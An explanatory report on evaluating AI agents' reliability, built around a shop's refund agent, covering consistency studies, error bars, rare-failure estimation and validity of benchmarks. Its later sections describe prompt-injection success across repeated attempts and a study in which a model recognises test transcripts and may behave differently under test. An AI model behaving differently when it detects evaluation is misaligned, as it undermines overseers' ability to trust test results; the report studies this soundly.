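The team should therefore measure calibration separately for these two groups. It can also run the same tasks with the right passage removed and see if confidence falls. If it doesn't, the team should base the decision to hand over a request partly on evidence from outside the LLM, such as low similarity between the request and the retrieved passages, or an expired policy page.

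### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues applied their twelve measures to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They tested the models on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires browsing the web, reading files or running code, and on the corrected set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench.

Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five careless-sounding versions of each request. In the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of a simulated fault.

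In late November 2026, Princeton University's tracker still listed the same 15 models. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results do not directly measure GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude 5 models. The table shows the range of scores across both benchmarks and the scores of the most accurate agent.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
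| Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Formats | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Ranking (AUROC) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
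| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Harm severity | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. They tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem. Costs also became less predictable on GAIA's harder questions.

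*Changed conditions.* Most agents coped well with faults and new formats, and eight of the 15 had a perfect score for faults. However, the fault test was easier than its 20% fault rate suggests. After injecting a fault, the software retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. A call therefore failed for good with probability 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%. An agent that made ten calls would have had a 19% chance of meeting at least one lasting failure. The shop's own fault test should count the failures that reach the LLM.

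Rewording the requests separated the models more clearly. Most recent models' performance fell only slightly on τ-bench, where a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid tool calls, but several models' performance fell much more on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search.

*Confidence.* Newer models were much better calibrated, especially Anthropic's. They were also better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models were worse than older ones. The most accurate agent in the table gave confidence scores that separated its successes from its failures little better than chance. Its Brier score of 0.81 (higher is better here) was below the 0.84 it could have gotten by reporting 80% confidence on every task.

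*Broken rules.* The newest models broke the fewest, and most violations were of low or medium severity.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Part of the contrast comes from the scale, though, which makes large improvements look small. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and confidence, and even the least accurate agent, which failed five tasks in six, scored 0.69. The highest score, 0.87, is less than half as far from a perfect score as 0.69 is. The average also depends on accuracy more than its designers intended, because it uses the Brier score for confidence.

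The study has other limits. It covers two benchmarks, one of them very small, with one set of surrounding code for each. An LLM judged the violations. Running the agents at temperature zero may have made them look steadier than they would be in products that use a higher temperature. The final version closed several leaks, including online copies of the benchmark and a file of GAIA's answers that the agent could read.

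Errors in the tasks particularly affected the confidence scores. Rabanser and colleagues found much better calibration on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set of 50. An agent looks overconfident if it solves a task, reports that it is sure and is then marked against a wrong answer key. The shop should check its own graders before attributing bad calibration to the agent.

### Testing the effect of a change

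The accuracy ratio can't show if a rewording made the agent fail on different tasks. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, therefore compared runs in pairs. For each task, they calculated the share of pairs in which both runs passed or both failed, with the original and altered requests pooled together, then averaged over *M* tasks. Their test of this agreement starts from the assumption that the agent is perfectly consistent and calculates

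*T* = √*M* × (average agreement − 1) / *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of agreement across tasks. If *T* is below about −1.64, the tester rejects perfect consistency at the usual 5% level.

Testing for perfect consistency is of little practical use, since one disagreement between two runs already disproves it. The formula would not even detect that disagreement, because if one task out of 500 shows a disagreement, *T* is exactly −1, however large the disagreement. A shop would learn more from testing whether agreement falls below a level chosen in advance, such as 95%.

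Their second test is more useful, because it separates the effect of a change from the agent's ordinary variation. It compares sequences of actions:

difference = average similarity of two normal runs + average similarity of two altered runs − 2 × average similarity of a normal run and an altered run

If the change has no effect, the expected difference is zero, even for a very erratic agent. Suppose two runs of the refund agent have an average similarity of 0.80 when both are normal or both use a carelessly worded request, but 0.70 when one is normal and the other uses a careless request. The difference is 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.20. The tester divides the average difference over all tasks by its standard error to judge whether chance could explain it.

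Raj and colleagues ran the tests on two agents, GPT-5 mini in OpenAI's Codex and Kimi K2 in the open-source OpenHands, using tasks in software repair, data transformation and function calling. When they paraphrased the instructions, translated them into another language and back, or added irrelevant text, agreement stayed between 0.75 and 0.90, or roughly 0.5 to 0.8 on the outcome consistency scale.

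Changes to the environment lowered success rates far more. In one test, Kimi K2's success rate fell to 25% when the agent had to fetch the description of a software problem through an issue-tracking tool instead of reading it in the prompt. It used a similar mix of actions, but in a different order. In another test, functions had to exchange data in XML instead of JSON (both are common data formats). Kimi K2 then succeeded on only 0.1% of tasks, because it kept writing XML that software couldn't read.

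Rabanser and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that agents tolerate new formats but are sensitive to wording. The two studies probably tested changes too different to compare. Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields and rewrote dates, then translated the agent's renamed parameters back before running a call. Raj and colleagues moved information to a new place or required output in a language the model wrote badly. The models and surrounding code also differed. A general robustness score is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will handle any particular change, and the shop should test the changes it expects, such as a new payment provider with its own error messages.

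These comparisons are also valid only if a reworded request still means the same thing, which Raj and colleagues acknowledge is hard to verify. "My lamp arrived broken" and "my lamp is broken" look interchangeable, but only the first clearly qualifies for a refund under the shop's policy.

### Will more capable models solve the problem?

Two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with, so reliability is worth measuring separately. Three of the 15 agents Rabanser and colleagues tested succeeded on 79% to 80% of tasks, but their AUROC was 0.66, 0.65 and 0.54, so a confidence cut-off would work noticeably worse for the third. One objection is that greater capability will make separate measurement unnecessary, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect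 model, but reply that agents remain far from perfect on realistic tasks and that people will keep giving them harder ones.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 groups of four, and those in each group require the same skill but differ in names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

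The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues estimated pass^4 for each question and multiplied the four results in a family, which gives the probability of being right in all 16 tries, four at each variant. The five models averaged 86% on this measure, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All five could get at least one of 16 tries right in every family.

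The drop from 97% to 86% is less alarming than it sounds, because requiring 16 right answers in a row would lower almost any score. If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, only 61% of families would have all 16 answers right. The models did better because their mistakes tended to fall on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and had a pass^4 of 97.5% on individual questions, so nearly all of its errors recurred when a question was repeated. For a model like that, testing new variants of a task would reveal more than repeating the old ones. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

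These results partly support the objection. The weakest model was right on 69% of single tries but 19% of complete families, so consistency rose steeply with accuracy. Better models have removed much of the problem on simple questions. The remaining errors still matter when a system handles many requests. The test also involved no tools and only one turn of conversation, whereas a refund takes several steps.

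Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, so the 86% is not an estimate for everyday requests either. They also have no matching figure for people, who answered the original question in each family only once, with 91% accuracy, and did not try the variants.

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its score for complete families rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on images. This matters to the shop because its refund agent sometimes asks for a photograph of the damage. A text-only test set would miss this weakness, so the team should include several photographs of each kind of damage, along with pictures of undamaged lamps, and count how often the agent judges all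 of them correctly.

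## How much a set of tests can prove, and failures too rare to see

Suppose staff grade the refund agent on one trial of each of 200 tasks drawn at random from the shop's request logs, and it succeeds on 168, or 84%. The shop wants to know how often the agent will succeed across all the requests customers send. These 200 tasks are only a sample of those requests, and a different sample would have given a slightly different figure.

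### The margin of error in a score

Count each success as 1 and each failure as 0. If the agent's true success rate is *p*, a single result has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent results has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the standard error. Using the observed 84% for *p* gives

standard error = √(0.84 × 0.16 / 200) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 79% to 89%. If the team repeated the test many times with new tasks, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true rate.

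That calculation uses the observed rate to work out its own error. The *Wilson interval* avoids this by considering every possible true rate and keeping those for which a score of 84% would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the possible rate. Solving for the two ends gives

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *s* is the score and *z* is 1.96. For 168 successes in 200 tasks, the interval runs from about 78% to 88%.

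The shop's 80% threshold falls inside that interval, so the agent could still be slightly too weak. A score of 84% on about 385 tasks would raise the lower end of the interval to 80%. But an agent whose true rate is 84% scores below 84% about half the time, so the shop would need about 750 tasks to have a four-in-five chance of getting a lower end of at least 80%.

Much current advice on error bars for LLM tests goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger, unseen population and borrows standard methods from other sciences. For a single score, Miller recommends the usual confidence interval.

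Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this interval is unreliable for small test sets. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies treating an average as normally distributed when the sample is large. They simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when every task succeeds. For 20 successes out of 20, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

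Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that treats all success rates as equally likely at first, then updates on the results. For 168 successes in 200, the Bayesian interval is also about 78% to 88%. At this size and success rate, the choice of method moves each end by less than a point. The choice matters more if the team reports a separate score for 20 voucher tasks, or counts wrong refunds and finds none.

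### Related tasks count for less

All these intervals assume that the tasks are independent. If the team made its 200 tasks by rewording 40 customers' cases five times each, an agent that misunderstands one case will probably fail several of its versions. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

clustered error = √(ordinary error² + (1/*n*²) × Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*))

The sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks *i* and *j* from the same group, and *s̄* is the average score. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the error only from 0.46 to 0.51.

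A simpler formula helps with planning. If each group has *m* tasks and the correlation between results in the same group is *ρ*, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With five versions of each case and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3. The shop's 200 tasks give about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 73% to 91%.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect using school mathematics problems generated from templates. The score's standard deviation between draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed about the same width, so with ten templates they contained the right value only 51% of the time.

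The experiment used one small model, and the penalty depends on how similar the grouped tasks are. Forty software-repair tasks drawn from two code repositories gave about the same precision as 26 chosen at random. The refund agent's reworded cases are probably closer to the mathematics variants than to different bugs in the same repository.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. When Qiu estimated uncertainty by resampling whole groups, the intervals contained the right value 85% of the time with ten templates and never with a single repository, because one group gives no information about how groups differ. Widening the ordinary interval using a correlation estimated from earlier results raised this to between 93% and 98% for the concentrated sets. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors were too small in small tests. Their Bayesian alternative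 did well, but they tested it on data simulated from the same model it assumed, which gave it an advantage.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Suppose the team rewrites the agent's prompt and runs the new version on the same 200 tasks.

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 162 | 6 |
| Old version fails | 14 | 18 |

The new version fixes 14 tasks and breaks six, so the score rises by four points, from 84% to 88%. Only the 20 tasks on which the versions differ help to show which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of those 20 would be as likely to be a fix as a break. The chance of 14 or more fixes would then be 5.8%, and the chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction would be twice that (*p* ≈ 0.12), so the gain could easily be due to chance.

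This *paired comparison* is more precise than comparing the two totals, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. The standard error of the four-point gain is 2.2 points when the team pairs the results and 3.5 when it treats the two runs as separate samples. The unpaired comparison would need more than twice as many tasks to be as precise. Miller calls the reduction in error "free", since the team only has to keep the result for each task.

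A *p*-value of 0.12 does not show that the new prompt makes no difference. The 95% interval for the gain runs from slightly below zero to about eight points, so the test was too small to settle the question. A *power analysis* works out the necessary size beforehand:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference / gain²

The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. If the versions differ on 10% of tasks and the true gain is four points, the variance is 0.10 − 0.04², or about 0.098, so the team needs about 480 tasks. With 200 tasks, it would miss a real four-point gain more than half the time.

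In Miller's example, detecting a three-point gain takes 969 questions, so Miller advises that new tests have at least 1,000. The 969 figure depends on assumptions about how much two models' scores vary and how closely they agree. A team testing a small change to one product may need fewer questions, because the two versions will behave the same way on most tasks.

Testing many changes also makes false positives more likely. If the team tries 20 prompts that make no real difference, about one will appear better or worse at the 5% level. The team should retest the best-scoring prompt on new tasks.

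### More tasks or more trials of each task?

Running each task several times reduces the noise from an agent that behaves differently from run to run. It can't reduce the error from having chosen these tasks and not others. With *n* tasks and *K* trials of each,

variance of the score = (*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

where *B* is the variance between tasks' true success rates and *W* is the average variance between trials of the same task. For an agent that succeeds 84% of the time, *B* and *W* add up to 0.134. If they are equal, the shop could spend 600 trials in these ways:

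| Tasks | Trials of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1.5 points |
| 200 | 3 | 2.1 points |
| 60 | 10 | 3.5 points |

For a fixed total of *T* trials, the variance is (*K* × *B* + *W*)/*T*, which is always lowest when *K* is 1. Messing found the same pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and then varying the prompt's wording.

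But tasks cost money to write and check. If a new task costs *c* times as much as a trial, the best number of trials per task is √(*c* × *W*/*B*). Suppose a task costs $5 and a trial costs 20 cents. Then *c* is 25, and the shop should run each task five times. Repeated trials are also the only way to measure consistency.

Repeating each question helps most when the team compares two versions of an erratic agent. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

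Setting the model's temperature to zero is a poor way to reduce the variation between trials. It may remove that variation, but the agent may then always pass or always fail a task it used to pass 60% of the time. In one of Miller's examples this triples *B*, so the score is no more precise than it would be with one ordinary trial per question. The test also no longer measures the system that customers will use.

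The team can use repeated trials more efficiently by concentrating them on tasks whose results vary. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a two-stage policy that runs a few trials of every task to find these, then runs more trials of them. Ideally, the number of trials is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the task's success rate, so a task that succeeds half the time gets between three and four times as many as one that succeeds 98% of the time. The team must then calculate each task's success rate and average those rates, because pooling all the trials would give too much weight to the tasks with more trials.

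*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) also divides a fixed budget between tasks and repeats. On a programming benchmark, its method narrowed the intervals by a median of 30.6% compared with choosing runs at random, with 1,100 outputs per model in both cases. Concentrating repeats this way makes the score on the existing tasks more precise, but it doesn't measure how the agent handles kinds of request that those tasks don't cover.

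### What zero failures can prove

Suppose the agent made no wrong refunds in the 200 trials. If its true rate of wrong refunds is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. After 200 clean trials, the upper limit is 3/200, or 1.5%, so an agent handling 10,000 requests a day could still be making 150 wrong refunds daily. The shop allows at most 1 wrong refund per 1,000 requests, and showing that the rate is below this takes about 3,000 clean trials. Showing that the agent discloses an address in fewer than one request in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean trials, which is as many requests as the shop receives in a month.

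*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that ordinary test sets are large enough to test for moderately rare failures. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests.

A single failure raises the number of trials needed.

| Wrong refunds found | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
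| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

The team should choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans 3,000 trials and adds more whenever a failure appears, a bad agent gets several chances to pass.

The shortest test is also hard for good agents to pass. An agent that makes one wrong refund per 2,000 requests errs half as often as the threshold allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a wrong refund. An agent with one wrong refund per 10,000 requests would pass 74% of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures is fairer to an agent that only just meets the threshold.

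The rule depends on several assumptions:

- *The trials are independent.* Running 200 tasks 15 times each gives 3,000 trials but still covers only 200 requests. If the agent always mishandles one kind of request that makes up 1 in 1,000, a random set of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none, however often the team repeats it.
- *The tasks are a random sample of future requests.* A clean result on easy requests says little about hard ones.
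- *The grader catches every failure.* If it misses a fifth of wrong refunds, the upper limit rises by a quarter.
- *The system stays the same.* If the team finds a wrong refund and fixes the cause, it needs a new sample.

Developers who publish a result of "0%" need to report the number of trials and what counted as a trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that leading developers count differently. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, an Anthropic count covered tasks with 30 attempts each, and the attempts allowed in a Google report ranged from five to 30, depending on the task. None of these counts can be used directly as *n* in the rule of three.

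### Oversampling and reweighting

Oversampling risky requests and then weighting the results, as described earlier, lets a team see more rare failures. Suppose 5% of the shop's requests involve vouchers or several orders. The team runs 1,500 trials on these and 1,500 on ordinary requests, and finds six wrong refunds among the risky requests and none among the others. The estimated overall rate is

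0.05 × 6/1,500 + 0.95 × 0/1,500 = 0.0002

or 0.2 per 1,000 requests, well within the shop's limit. But for ordinary requests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/1,500, or 2 per 1,000. Since these make up 95% of requests, they alone could put the agent over its limit. Oversampling has made the estimate for risky requests more precise and left the shop knowing less about the rest. It works best when there is separate evidence that the rest are safe, such as code in the refund tool that makes a wrong payment impossible.

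Researchers apply the same idea, called *importance sampling*, to the model's outputs. They sample from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then give each failure a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 100 of 1,000 altered outputs fail, and each failing output is one-thousandth as likely under the original model, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

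In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often models give harmful answers. It matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also showed that trying each request once can miss many that sometimes get harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. Harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor predictor for another.

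The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model from a provider usually lacks. It also fails if the altered model makes different mistakes from the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared reweighted estimates with direct counts on programming tasks. When samples from the altered model included few of the original model's kinds of failure, the estimates were far below the direct count, or far above it if one rare failure with a huge weight dominated the result. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. A tester who sees only the reweighted estimate may not notice it.

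Other methods break a rare failure into steps that are each more common. Suppose 1 in 20 customers mentions two orders, the LLM picks the wrong one in 1 in 50 of those cases, and the refund tool's checks miss 1 in 10 of those errors. Then 1 request in 10,000 leads to a refund for the wrong order, and the team can measure the rate of each step with far fewer trials than it would need to measure the overall rate directly. The estimate leaves out any other way the same failure could happen.

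Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied a version of this to a model's internal activity, for outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It often beat the best earlier method when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. The models had only one to four layers, so they were far simpler than a model that runs a working agent. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, so they don't need an altered one. They repeatedly shift effort toward unfinished answers that look likely to end in failure, but they still need the model's internal signals to judge which answers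 those are.

### Forecasting from the most failure-prone requests

A request that succeeds in testing may still have a small chance of failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use those small chances to forecast failures that no test has yet produced:

1. Estimate each test request's probability *p* of producing the failure, either by running it many times or from the model's own token probabilities.
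2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the rarer requests that will arrive after release.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 of the refund agent's requests have at least a 10⁻³ chance of a wrong refund, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻² chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. A straight line on this scale means that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The riskiest request in 10,000, about one a day, would then have a 10^−1.33 chance, or 4.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 would have a 13% chance.

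Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 test requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. About a third of forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Most of these tests tracked the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

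The method assumes that future requests resemble the test requests. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to toxic messages that people had sent to chatbots, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 messages was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the next 2,050.

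Their two reasons are that the line may curve upwards beyond the test data and that the test may lack a rare but dangerous kind of request. Fitting the line better cannot solve the second problem if the common requests carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrain the model so that its failures follow the line. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but by a factor of only about three on the real messages.

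Angell and colleagues report that forecasts from their own estimates predicted the worst cases among unseen requests well. However, they split 25 rewordings of each question at random between the test and the forecast, so most questions probably appeared in both. The forecast also covered only about twice as many requests as the test. For the refund agent, this kind of forecast is better for choosing which requests to inspect than for showing that wrong refunds are rarer than 1 in 1,000.

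### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

A team looking for failures should test where it expects to find them. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) automates this by using earlier results and the potential harm in each scenario to choose which one to test next. This suits a team that wants to fix the worst problems before its budget runs out.

Such a search doesn't measure the failure rate. If 300 tests aimed at weak points produce 12 wrong refunds, that doesn't mean the agent makes wrong refunds on 4% of ordinary requests. If the search finds nothing, the rule of three doesn't apply either, because the tests weren't drawn at random. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare ever to happen in use and still miss more common ones. The shop needs a search to find faults, then a random sample to estimate how often the repaired agent fails.

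### Resistance to repeated attacks

An attacker can also search for an attack that works, trying again after each failure. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Real results can differ a lot from this formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

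| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The measured curve flattens, probably because some attacks or targets are much harder than others and repeating a hopeless attempt rarely helps. A tester therefore can't calculate the 100-attempt figure from the single-attempt one. A claim that a system resists 95% of attacks could be based on the top row of this table and omit the bottom one.

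Newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios for agents that use a web browser. These scenarios aren't a random sample of future attacks, because attackers will choose whatever the test left out, so the 2.3% upper limit from the rule of three doesn't apply. The result also covers only Anthropic's own software, not a refund agent built on the same model.

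The shop should report its own results as a curve showing the share of attacks that succeed within one, ten and 100 attempts, and record whether the testers could change their approach after each failure. It can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. If staff take over any account after three refused claims, the success rate within three attempts matters most for a single account, although a fraudster with ten accounts would still get 30 attempts.

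## Why good test results may not carry over to use

The error bars in the previous section reflect only the random choice of tasks, not systematic differences between the test and real use. If simulated customers always give their order number and real ones often forget it, running more simulated conversations will narrow the error bars but won't remove the error caused by that difference.

### When people supply the input

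The clearest measurement of this problem comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults what they would do in everyday medical scenarios, such as having a persistent headache. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the best action in each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants used one of three LLMs, while the control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website.

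| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during a participant's conversation with the model | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Participants also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of them were correct.

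People with an LLM were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition, and about as likely to choose the right action. The scoring may exaggerate the gap between people and models. An answer needed only one relevant condition to count as correct, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for real users, would not have predicted these results. On questions from medical licensing exams, models sometimes scored above 80% on topics where the people using them scored below 20%. When LLMs played the patients, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, but how well they did on a given scenario was unrelated to how well people did. The models date from 2024 and the participants were only imagining their symptoms, so today's figures could be quite different.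 Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher exam score would not show that they are.

The shop can look for the same losses. It first gives the agent each case with every relevant fact in one message. Then it describes the situation to people who don't know the refund policy and lets them write to the agent in their own words. For each conversation, it records whether the agent received the facts it needed and whether the customer got the right result. It records the result because a customer might take a request for a photograph as a polite refusal and give up, even though the agent's decision would look reasonable in the transcript.

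### A test narrower than the need

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what people take it to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These shares are approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

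The review divides a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, a task that stands in for that phenomenon, and a metric that scores the task. If any of these is poorly matched to the next, the score is misleading. Some mathematics benchmarks, for example, reuse exams that ban calculators. These exams use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle harder numbers.

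Code written by AI can pass automated tests and still be rejected by the people who maintain the software. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix reported problems in open-source projects, and automated tests decide whether each fix works. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an AI evaluation research organisation, had four maintainers of three of these projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgements.

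The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. After this correction, the automated scores were still 24 percentage points higher on average than the maintainers' approval rates. Some of the rejected changes were just untidy, but others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

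METR does not conclude that the agents could not produce acceptable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their changes after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

Tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, programmers often write a project's tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. In a small check of 27 problems, METR found valid changes that the tests had rejected for only one problem, so on this benchmark the wrongly rejected solutions fell far short of offsetting the wrongly accepted ones.

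A similar review would suit the refund agent. The team mixes 50 of the agent's conversations that the grader passed with 50 that experienced staff handled, removes anything that identifies the writer, and asks refund staff which ones they would have been happy to send. Suppose they approve 60% of the agent's conversations and 80% of their colleagues'. The agent's approval rate is then three-quarters of the staff's, and the team can read the agent's rejected conversations to find problems the grader missed.

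### Systems that recognise or exploit a test

An LLM can often tell a test from real use, and it may then behave differently. In a study at OpenAI, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. For every kind of traditional test, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with only 5.38% of real conversations. The tests included two that OpenAI uses in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Most of the tests were recognizable from obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

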